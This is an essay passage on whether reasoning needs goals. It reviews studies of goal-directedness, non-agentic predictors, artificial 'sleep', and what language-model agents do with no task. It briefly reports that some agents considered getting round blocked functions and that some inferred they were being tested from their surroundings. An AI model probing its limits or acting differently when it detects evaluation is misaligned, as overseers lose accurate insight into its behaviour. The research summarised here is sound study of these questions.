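The goal a system represents can differ from the one rewarded in training. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is always in the top right-hand corner. The program may learn to head for the corner, and nobody will notice until the exit moves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem goal misgeneralization. The paper also points out that a language model may act on goals that aren't in its instructions. Because it learns from text written by people who have goals, it may infer what a certain kind of person would want and write as that person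 would.

Running an artificial system without an instruction is about as ambiguous as "rest" in a brain scanner, because the effects of training remain and the system may still represent a goal.

### A measure of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues some goal than by guessing at random.

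In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares with cheese at one end, and runs either towards the cheese or away from it. A utility function expresses the supposed goal by giving each outcome a number, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation goes like this:

1. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it pursues it. The predicted probability of an action is then exp(β × the action's utility), divided by the sum of the same quantity for both actions. A larger β means a more reliable pursuit of cheese, and β = 0 means moving at random.
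2. Choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does. The score for a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual moves.
3. Subtract the score for random guessing, which is log(1/2), or −0.69.

Suppose the mouse runs towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β is log 2, because exp(log 2) is 2 and exp(−log 2) is ½, and 2 ÷ 2½ is 0.8. The average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The same calculation works for other mice:

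| Moves towards the cheese | Best β | Average score | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position perfectly predicts the mouse's moves. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. Success at an easy task counts for less. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, even a perfect program scored lower, because reaching the target was weaker evidence that the program had been aiming for it.

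A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. If those outcomes include the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would reveal little. But the text may be the only evidence of whether a piece of written reasoning had a goal.

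The measure also could not distinguish between Ruth's two inferences. Suppose the action is concluding that the shop is shut and the outcome is avoiding a wasted trip. Her conclusions about shops might well score highly, but they would score the same whether she reached them at the kitchen table or in the shower, because the measure can show that behaviour fits a goal but not that anyone had the goal in mind.

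### Ability, effort and internal maps

A system may also get a low score because it lacks the ability to reach a goal it is pursuing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to allow for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

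In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, and could first measure the blocks any number of times with an inaccurate instrument. The researchers separately tested how well it could estimate the height of a single block. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, that the model should reach 17 given its measuring ability, and that it actually reaches 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if it did as well as its measurements allowed.

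Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Even the best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall slightly short on some tasks. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current models. The method is still useful because it distinguishes a model that doesn't pursue a goal from one that is unable to reach it.

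Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked for a goal inside a language model. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

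The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Someone who knew only the instruction would not have predicted this. The model may have represented the key as worth having, or it may simply tend to move towards keys because they usually matter in the games and stories it learned from.

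Arghal and colleagues investigated what the model represented by training separate programs to read information from its internal activity, much as Liu and colleagues had decoded pictures from people's brain activity. The programs recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in writing, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. These findings are much better evidence that the model represents a goal than behaviour alone, though a program can sometimes read information that the model itself doesn't use. The researchers assigned the goal, so the study doesn't show whether the model represents one when nobody has given it a task.

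### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would draw conclusions without pursuing goals. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available observations and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate how probable an answer is, given a question and its context. If someone supplied Ruth's two beliefs and asked whether the hardware shop was open, the machine should return a probability close to zero.

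Some researchers distinguish an agent's intelligence from its ability to act and its goal-directedness, and they hope to keep the intelligence while removing the goals. Each question has one correct probability according to the machine's world model, so a perfectly trained machine could not choose an answer for its effects. The answer could still have effects, as when a forecast influences an election. To avoid this, users can ask what would happen if the forecaster didn't exist or its answer had no effect on the world.

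Real training only approximates an ideal predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the argument depends on assumptions about the training process and how rare such predictors are.

If this machine would count as reasoning, the explicit-end thesis is false, because the machine would represent no goal of its own. It would still have a functional aim, to estimate probabilities correctly, and a standard for judging its answers. A defender of explicit ends could reply that the user who asks the question has the goal and the machine only calculates. McHugh and Way might also doubt that it reasons, since they count something as inference only if the thinker does it herself. The proposal shows fairly clearly how conclusions could follow from evidence without a represented goal,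 but whether this is reasoning depends on issues unrelated to goals.

The same machine could also be part of an agent. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that a user could ask how likely each possible action was to achieve a goal, then carry out the best one. The user and the predictor together would pursue the goal, but the predictor would make each estimate in the same way as before. This resembles Vermaire's view of Winifred, who had a goal in thinking about the gin but drew her conclusion without one.

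### Choosing what to think about

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern makes an older and more general argument against systems that only answer questions. It suggests the following objection to inference without goals:

1. No system has the time or computing power to draw every conclusion open to it.
2. So something has to select which information it works on and for how long.
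3. Selecting well means choosing what will be useful for some purpose.
4. So a system that infers well needs a goal.

Gwern gives good evidence for the benefits of selection. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the results are clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Many neural networks also do better with attention mechanisms, which concentrate computation on the relevant parts of the input. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a question-answering system by only answering questions, so it should do at least as well, provided it can learn when other actions don't help.

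A purpose can guide what a system selects without the system representing it as a goal. Training shapes an attention mechanism so that it usually picks out useful words, which gives it a functional aim. A user can also make the selection by choosing which questions to ask. Bengio and colleagues add that scientists could use the system's probabilities to design experiments, without needing an agent that seeks knowledge for itself.

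Gwern's argument is also about how well systems infer, not what makes something an inference. Grice's compulsive logician, who never stops applying the rules, would be very bad at choosing what to infer, but she would still be making inferences. The source of an idle system's topics therefore needs explaining, and developers have given quite different answers.

### Thinking before the question arrives

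Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, noticed that a language model is often "idling" while it already has material that a user will ask about, such as a document or the code of a program. Normally, the model receives the context c and the question q together and produces an answer a. Lin and colleagues split this into two steps:

S(c) → c′

T(q, c′) → a

In step S, the model reads the context before anyone has asked a question and rewrites it as c′, adding conclusions that might be useful. In step T, it uses c′ to answer the question. Suppose the context says that a bakery sells 40 loaves a day at £3 each and spends £50 a day on ingredients. The model could work out in advance that the bakery takes in £120 a day and has £70 left. If a user then asks how much is left after a seven-day week, the model only has to multiply £70 by seven to get £490.

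With preparation, models needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on one set and 18 percent on the other. When ten questions shared a context, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower, assuming that computation costs ten times as much while a user is waiting. However, o1 gained little from preparation, and on the easier problems, models that could reason at length after seeing the question did slightly better without preparation. Lin and colleagues suspect that the extra conclusions distracted these models.

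The preparation has a goal even though it has no particular question to answer. The developers told the model to draw conclusions that might be useful later, and the benefit was greatest when the question was easy to predict from the context. The model is like a student reading a chapter for an exam whose questions she hasn't seen, who may reach many conclusions nobody will ask about. The results show that a system can draw useful conclusions before anyone has asked a question, but they don't show that it can do so without a goal.

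### A daydreaming loop

Gwern's more recent essay *LLM Daydreaming* describes a process that doesn't start with a context somebody has chosen. It has four steps:

1. Retrieve two items at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. Have a language model, the generator, look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have another model, the critic, rate the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
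4. Add the best results to the store, so that later rounds can combine them with something else.

Gwern offers this as a guess about how brains produce sudden ideas and as something developers could build. The search would be expensive because most pairs have nothing interesting in common. A store of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs, and each new item adds at least 1,000 more. Gwern guesses the search could make a model's work up to 20 times as expensive. As a theory of the brain, random pairing is hard to reconcile with Klinger's experiments, in which people's goals influenced what came to mind.

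In a machine, the first step is a random choice, so no goal guides it. Goals guide the second step, where the generator is instructed to produce a hypothesis, an analogy or a research question, and the third, where the critic keeps only what its developers would want.

Suppose the store holds the facts that today is a public holiday and that the shops in Ruth's town close on public holidays, and the loop happens to draw this pair. The generator may well conclude that the hardware shop is shut. The critic would probably discard this conclusion because it is neither surprising nor very useful to a researcher, but the two facts support it equally well either way. The critic's goal affects which conclusions are kept, but changing its criteria wouldn't change whether the generator had drawn an inference. The generator's instruction is harder to discount, because if a developer made it vaguer or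 left it out, the model might produce a string of associations instead of a conclusion.

### Breakthroughs on assigned problems

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel had asked why language models, despite knowing so much, had never made a major discovery. In a 2025 essay on this question, Gwern suggested that the models lacked both the ability to keep learning and anything like the brain's default mode network (DMN).

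That premise is out of date. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that methods that generate and score many candidate solutions have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A bound is a limit on how large or small an unknown quantity can be.

Such a method can't score anything until somebody has chosen a problem. These results therefore came from assigned problems, and a system doesn't need idle processing to make a discovery. Mathematics suits this approach because checking a candidate solution often takes almost no time or money, so a system can generate many and keep the best. Zitnik contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test of an idea is slow and expensive.

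The daydreaming loop also generates candidates and keeps the best, but nobody gives it a problem, and its critic has to judge whether an idea is interesting as well as whether it makes sense. Gwern's remaining claim is that idle search would find connections nobody would think to ask about. Success on assigned problems doesn't test that claim. It also doesn't support the explicit-end thesis, because it shows only that reasoning works well with a goal, not that it needs one.

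### Systems that "sleep"

Lin and colleagues' method and Gwern's loop both use written instructions to direct processing. In 2026, two groups described forms of artificial sleep in which the direction comes mainly from training.

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that periodically stops taking in text. It goes over its recent text several times, stores what it needs in a fixed-size internal memory, and then erases the text. One test uses rows of 24 ones and zeros that change by a simple rule. A 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. The model sees four rows, losing access to each before it sees the next. Later it must give the first digit each row would have after the rule has been applied a certain number of times, with no time to work through the changes.

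Ordinary versions of the model did much worse as the number of changes grew, even though they had no more digits to remember. Performance improved when the model went over the text more times before erasing it, especially on problems that required many steps. Much of the necessary work therefore seems to happen during this sleep phase, when the model receives no new input.

The model has no written instruction to work out the later rows. The direction comes from training, in which the developers adjusted the model to reduce its errors on the questions that follow a sleep. This makes Lee and colleagues' design a clearer example of a functional aim than sleep-time compute. The model needn't represent that aim, just as a sleeping rat needn't represent better turns tomorrow. The processing may not count as reasoning, though, because repeatedly updating an internal memory could be closer to a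 calculation inside the hippocampus than to anything Ruth does.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage sleep process for language models. In the first stage, the model transfers recent knowledge from parts that change quickly to parts that change slowly, and activates some unused capacity to avoid overwriting older knowledge. In the second stage, called "dreaming", it writes its own practice material and learns from it. It also picks some of its specialised components at random, even if they are unrelated, to mix different kinds of knowledge.

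The dreaming needs no human supervision, but it does have a goal, which is to improve the model's performance. The model produces its practice material through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. Random mixing makes this material varied, and the reward determines what the model learns from it.

### Agents with a default mode module

Some developers copy the brain's networks more directly. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built simulated people using the triple network model in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*. An "executive" module handles plans and decisions. A "DMN" module generates imagined past or future scenes, reflections on the character's own personality and on other people, or wandering thoughts, with partly random rules determining which. A "salience" module switches between the two, usually activating the DMN module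 when the character is relaxed but occasionally interrupting a task to do so.

The researchers simulated eight characters living in a small town, then had three people rate their behaviour in three scenes on a scale from 0 to 5. Adding a mind-wandering function raised the average variety rating from 2.73 to 3.93 but hardly changed the ratings for consistency and credibility. After a failed job interview, for example, characters without the function usually took a walk or talked to a friend, while a character with it might remember a book about protecting animals and go to an animal shelter.

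The module made behaviour more varied, as it was designed to, but we can learn little from this about the brain or about reasoning. Dong and colleagues built in the assumption that the two networks suppress each other, which is too simple for people. A rating for variety also doesn't show whether the character went to the shelter because the book gave it a reason to, or only because one thought led to another.

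### Models that resemble the default mode network

Researchers have also compared the internal activity of ordinary language models with activity in the human DMN. Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, used brain scans of 170 people who had thought of creative uses for everyday objects. They gave language models of many sizes the same instructions and objects, and recorded the models' internal activity.

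A brain scan and a model's activity are too different to compare directly, so the researchers compared patterns of similarity. For example, if a brick and a paving stone produced similar activity in a person's default mode network (DMN), while a kite produced quite different activity, the researchers checked whether the same was true in the model. The more closely the two sets of similarities match, the better the model aligns with the brain.

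Larger models tended to align better with the default mode network (a correlation of 0.55), as did models that gave more creative answers (0.52). The researchers found no such correlations when people and models listed ordinary features of the objects, or when the researchers compared the models with a brain network that controls movement. The evidence is weaker than it looks because each correlation appeared under a different method of summarising the models' activity and was weaker under the other method. Both correlations also weakened once the models had started to write their answers.

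The resemblance between large models and the DMN seems to depend on the task, so it does not show that the models have developed something like a daydreaming network. The people in the scanner were trying to think of creative uses, so their DMN activity accompanied thinking with an explicit goal. The models had the same instruction, and the alignment was clearest while they were processing it. When Ismayilzada and colleagues replaced the instruction with an empty input or, in another test, a row of meaningless symbols, model size and creativity no longer correlated significantly with alignment. Anyone looking for idle thought in a language model would have to keep it running without a task.

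## What language-model agents do when given no task

A language model runs only when something calls it, so a researcher who wants to see what it does without a task still has to write an opening message and keep calling it. Researchers usually do this with a loop, a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, shows it the results and calls it again. In these runs, some agents have designed algorithms or gone bowling with a simulated rock, and others have opened the same files over and over. Their behaviour depends partly on the opening message and the loop, which can include instructions even when they set no task.

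### Projects and self-examination

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and whatever the agent wrote at the end of one cycle became a note to itself at the start of the next. The agent could save notes in a permanent memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly but usually didn't start a conversation. The prompt included the statement "You have no external task and can do what you want", but it also described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and added that "you must proactively choose what to explore".

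Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find food by following chemical trails, and came up with a "negative pheromone" that would keep simulated ants away from bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea and, since it couldn't run code, went through it step by step and found four bugs. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One running on Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by rereading its notes instead, and decided that next time it would predict only the type of action. In the other seven runs, the agent theorised about its own nature. One running on Claude Opus 4.1 compared its identity to a jazz improvisation.

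The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects and all three Opus 4.1 runs were theorising, while Grok 4 produced one run of each kind. If the pattern had nothing to do with the model, there would be about a 1 in 2,650 chance that all six GPT-5 and o3 runs would be among the seven projects. This figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the two models were singled out after the results were known. Szeider also used settings that left little or no randomness in the choice of words, so repeated runs of one model would tend to be alike anyway.

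The operator also influenced some runs. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom", and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. An Opus agent ended by reflecting on finitude after the operator mentioned being mortal.

### Reading without acting

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, found much less initiative in ten mostly small or older models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4. They put the agents in four simulated workplaces: a city dividing a budget, a hospital planning its wards, a college preparing a course catalogue, and a local authority monitoring its waterways. Each workplace was a set of files with unfinished work, such as a pending review or a gap in the data. The agents could list, read and write files, create folders, run simple programs, or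 finish. The files changed only when the agent changed them.

The three open-ended prompts were "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". A fourth prompt asked for a short file summarising the other files. Each model ran 15 times on every combination of prompt and workplace, with up to 50 turns per run. There were 2,400 runs in total, of which 1,800 were open-ended.

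The agents read the records in 96.9 percent of open-ended runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7 percent. When the prompt asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0 percent of runs, although they read the records in only half of them.

Kozachek and Srivastava classed 80.3 percent of the open-ended runs as idle, meaning that the agent wrote no file and kept going until it ran out of turns or time. An agent could be active throughout an idle run. Across all 2,400 runs, 84.1 percent of turns went on exploring the files, and in 27.3 percent the agent opened a file it had already read. In one idle run with the prompt "Do what you want", Mistral Small opened the introductory file at turn 1 and was still rereading it at turn 50. Claude Sonnet 4, with the same prompt and files, read everything once, stated that its understanding was complete and finished at turn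 9. Because Claude stopped before it ran out of turns or time, its run didn't count as idle, although it did much less than Mistral Small.

Some of the idle agents may have been waiting for instructions. In 32.4 percent of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one.

The study builds on 1,000 earlier runs by Kozachek, which used the same ten models and four prompts in a sandbox with almost nothing to work on. Agents produced something in 16.0 percent of the open-ended sandbox runs, which isn't significantly different from the 18.7 percent in the workplaces. So the workplace agents weren't inactive for lack of material. With real records available, agents reread more and spent fewer turns testing the limits of the system, for example by thinking about how to get round blocked functions.

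### Games on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a body and much more time. Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours alone on a simulated island with hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. Each agent perceived the island as a list of objects and their positions, and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Every hour, the program reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation but kept its note files.

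The first message was just "Begin", but the agents also read a file that described them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever an agent stopped, the program sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

The agents built towers, climbed hills, and invented versions of bowling and basketball. One drew a new figure in blocks every hour for 25 hours. Another celebrated fifty juggling catches, then checked the timings and realised the block had never really been in the air. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues describe such goals as held lightly, because they shape an activity without serving anything beyond it. An agent that accidentally threw the ring into the sea gave up on ring-throwing and built a heart out of blocks as a memorial.

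Sometimes an agent paused. After building a spiral galaxy, one wrote that it was resting on its edge, and answered several automatic messages with only a full stop. This is much closer to resting than any behavior that counted as idle in the workplaces.

Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour on each of four set tasks and compared these experienced agents with 13 new ones that had the same model but no notes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the new ones. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, and the new ones 3.5. Only three experienced agents failed to throw a block onto that point from the ground, compared with more than half of the new ones. The two groups did not clearly differ in how tall a single tower they could build.

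The model itself hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the notes. The island has enough blocks for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other tasks stayed the same. Notes could also hurt performance. One agent had written that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform. The new agents had spent no time on the island, so the comparison shows that experience helps, but not that play teaches more than 30 hours of set exercises would.

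To test how much the curiosity file mattered, the researchers ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is fairly good evidence that Opus 4.7 doesn't need to be told to be curious, but five runs aren't many, and other instructions remained. The program still sent its automatic messages, and the template for the agents' notes included instructions to mark which beliefs were untested and say what would confirm or refute them, which comes close to suggesting that they run experiments.

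### A budget and a timer

In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran on the real internet for about twelve weeks. They could publish writing, build websites, and talk to people and each other on Discord, a chat service. A timer woke them at intervals, and every call to a model cost money. An agent that ran out of money would stop for good, so it had a constant reason to save and earn even though nobody assigned it tasks. No agent earned enough to keep going on the original balance of $600, so the researchers had to provide a basic income of $15 a day. One agent eventually sold a book of its essays for $5.

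At first the agents mostly replied to messages from others. The software's default prompt described each agent as a "personal assistant" and included the line "You have no independent goals". In late April the researchers replaced that wording with a description of the agents as artificial life living in the real world, and spontaneous messages then rose steeply.

This rise is hard to interpret. A message counted as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, even if a timer had just woken the agent or a background process had suggested something for it to do. Masumori and colleagues also made several changes during the run, and they accept that they can't separate the agents' own tendencies from the effects of the new description.

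### Models talking to copies of themselves

Researchers have also left two copies of a model talking to each other. In the best-known result, from Claude's developer Anthropic, more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, as Ko and Geiping recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). Anthropic called this end state "spiritual bliss". An end state that conversations repeatedly reach is called an attractor. One possible explanation is that each copy sends back a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, so a small bias grows with every turn.

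Claude isn't the only model whose conversations with itself turn spiritual or symbolic. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), this happened within the first half of conversations between copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and continued to the end. For the blog post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, models talked to themselves for 30 turns after prompts such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and one pair ended up repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" to each other. A reader of the post noticed that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know at once that they were talking to another AI, and asked whether they had been given the same system prompt as the other models.

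The most common topic varies by model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests with 200 conversations per model, reports that it was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72 percent, and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5, at about 50 percent.

Ko and Geiping ran their own experiment with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial subjects, so their models did have a topic. Copies of different models started out saying similar things and drifted towards different end points, even when the researchers gave them neutral roles instead of opposing sides. To measure how distinct the end points were, they divided the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own messages. Every model scored above 1, which they took to mean that its end points were separate from those of its nearest neighbour. But the average squared distance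 breaks down like this:

distance between A and B = spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres

Dividing by the spread of A gives a score of at least 1 whatever the models do, and two models with the same centre and spread would score 2. Half of the eight models scored below 2. The score is therefore poor evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right, since the plotted conversations do separate by model and *Worldviews in Large Language Models* reports similar clusters.

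### Why the results differ

The studies of single agents differ in almost every part of the set-up:

| Study | What kept the agent going | What it remembered | What it could act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | Ten automatic cycles | A note to itself and a memory store | Its own notes and a human operator |
| Kozachek and Srivastava | Up to 50 turns, unless it finished | One continuous run | Workplace files |
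| Cloos and colleagues | Automatic messages and hourly restarts | Notes that survived each restart | A simulated island |
| Masumori and colleagues | A timer and background processes | A growing network of memories | Websites, chat and payments |

Ability explains part of the difference. A language model judging the island transcripts scored Opus 4.7 about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each of four signs of play. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that open-source models explored little when given up to 100 steps and no task. It also found that training models on set tasks by rewarding success could make them worse at exploring, so a model can be good at tasks and still do little without one. On the island, five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents, even with the curiosity file. The GPT-5.5 agents spent much of their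 time resting or working on their own files.

Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in two of the studies. In Szeider's loop, it spent all three of its runs investigating or theorising about itself. It produced something in 32.2 percent of open-ended runs in the workplaces and in 10.7 percent in the empty sandbox. Since the model was the same, the set-up must account for much of the difference. Some of the difference comes from how activity was counted, because an agent that theorised in the workplace without writing a file would have counted as idle.

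Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's output a good deal. Kozachek and Srivastava reworded their prompts for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the college workplace, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60 percent of runs after "Do what you want", but in 0 and 100 percent after two other sentences with the same meaning, with ten runs for each wording. Both models kept their general style. Llama still wrote generic filler, and Qwen still mostly wrote nothing.

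The program that restarts and prompts an agent has a large effect on long runs. Cloos and colleagues found that without hourly restarts, their agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The repeated restarts and prompts to continue therefore partly explain the agent's thirty hours of lively activity on the island.

Agents also tend to work on whatever their environment contains. Szeider's agents had little besides their own notes and an operator, and in more than half of the runs the agent turned to its own nature. In early runs on the island, before the researchers had sealed it off properly, some agents worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it might be testing. In later runs, when agents could see only the island, they played with blocks.

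### Where the goals come from

The more active agents may be supplying their own goals. The juggler on the island set a target, worked towards it, checked whether it had succeeded, and tightened the rules when it hadn't. It seems to have had an explicit goal, since the target it wrote down guided what it did next. However, the evidence comes only from what the agents wrote and did. Arghal and colleagues looked inside a model for a goal they had assigned, but nobody has looked inside these agents for goals they set themselves.

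It is also possible that the agents are carrying out a hidden instruction to be active. Prompts meant to leave an agent free often contain one. Szeider's o3 agent gave itself the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", whose last words repeat the prompt's description of the agent. One prompt in *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated world, states that the agent has "no set goal" but then lists exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting as suggestions. Other systems are designed to find something to do. The loop in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) includes a step in which the agent sets its own task. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) starts work once its user has been away for 30 minutes, choosing from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement.

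A hidden instruction like this can explain why an agent acts at all, but not why it chooses a particular activity. Nobody told the agents on the island to go bowling, for example. A child sent out to play is obeying her parents, but she is also trying to win the game she has chosen. A better test of the hidden instruction would be to tell agents that they may stop for good whenever they like, and then leave them alone when they do. The agents in the workplaces could finish at any time and received no messages urging them on, yet most kept rereading until they ran out of turns. It is hard to attribute this to the prompt, especially when the prompt consisted only of "You have no assigned task".

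Szeider thinks the agents were most likely reproducing patterns from the human writing they learned from. This fits the consistency of each model, and also the tendency of the models that produced most in the empty sandbox to produce most in the workplaces (a rank correlation of 0.79). But training can't fully explain what the agents on the island found out. Six of them discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which even the island's designers didn't know. Training may have given the agents a habit of experimenting, but their conclusions depended on what happened to the block.

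An agent's goals can come from training and still be its own, just as Ruth's wish to paint her hall may come from her upbringing and still be hers. So the most likely explanation of the island runs is that training made certain activities attractive to the model, the loop kept it going, and the agent then set itself particular goals and pursued them.

If that is right, most of the agents' reasoning was directed, so it can't refute the explicit-end thesis. A conclusion that an agent wasn't looking for would be better evidence against it. Cloos and colleagues describe an agent that threw a block while jumping and noticed that it went unusually far. The agent proposed that thrown objects keep some of the thrower's speed. To test this, it threw a block on the way down, expecting a shorter throw, and the throw was shorter. The test plainly had a goal, but the proposal seems to have come from surprise,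 much as Martin's conclusion about Clare came from two remarks that didn't fit together. A defender of explicit ends could reply that the agent's instructions had given it a standing goal of learning about the island.

In open-ended runs in the workplaces, agents running on the nine models other than Claude mentioned at least one piece of unfinished business 72 percent of the time but worked on one only 4.3 percent of the time. Some of these problems become visible only when the agent compares several files, so mentioning one may take an inference. Others, such as a review marked as pending, the agent could read directly in a file. Even when agents inferred a problem and did nothing about it, the inference may have had a purpose, because they may have been looking for something to do.

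### Are the agents' minds wandering?

Irving's test for guidance is whether a person would feel pulled back to her topic after a distraction, and we can at least check whether an agent returns to what it was doing. A restart interrupted the agents on the island every hour, and they often took up old activities again, as one did with drawing in blocks for 25 hours. But each agent began the hour by reading notes on its earlier activities, which led it back to them. A student whose thoughts have drifted to a camping trip has no such notes and may never return to the trip if interrupted. The agents on the island are therefore less like a daydreamer than like a person with a free afternoon who reads about her hobbies in her diary. Szeider's agents had even more guidance, because each cycle ended with a written plan for the next.

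Models talking to copies of themselves come closer to undirected thought, since nothing outside the conversation keeps them on a topic. But these conversations often narrow until they repeat themselves, which is more like rumination or a tune stuck in someone's head than a wandering mind that moves from groceries to a joke to a camping trip. An agent in the workplaces that opens the same file for the tenth time has no obvious goal, but it isn't drifting from one thing to another either.

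Irving's test also requires a feeling, but an agent's report of one is weak evidence. The Gemini agent whose prediction failed wrote that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to consult its notes before acting, which sounds like what the test requires. Szeider had all six models rate the experience behind every run from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Ratings of the same run sometimes ranged from 1 to 9, depending on which model was judging. GPT-5 always gave its own runs a 1, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave its own an average of 8.3.

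Without better evidence that agents have feelings, only the behavioural part of the test applies to them. Klinger's explanation of where the mind wanders depends on an emotional response to cues, so it doesn't carry over to agents without that evidence either.

The share of workplace runs that counted as idle cannot be compared with the usual estimates of how often people's minds wander, either. Those estimates count task-unrelated thoughts, which an agent without a task does not have. People's minds also wander without being prompted, often while they are trying to concentrate on something else. But after the agent beside its galaxy replied with a full stop, its model computed nothing more until the next automatic message arrived.
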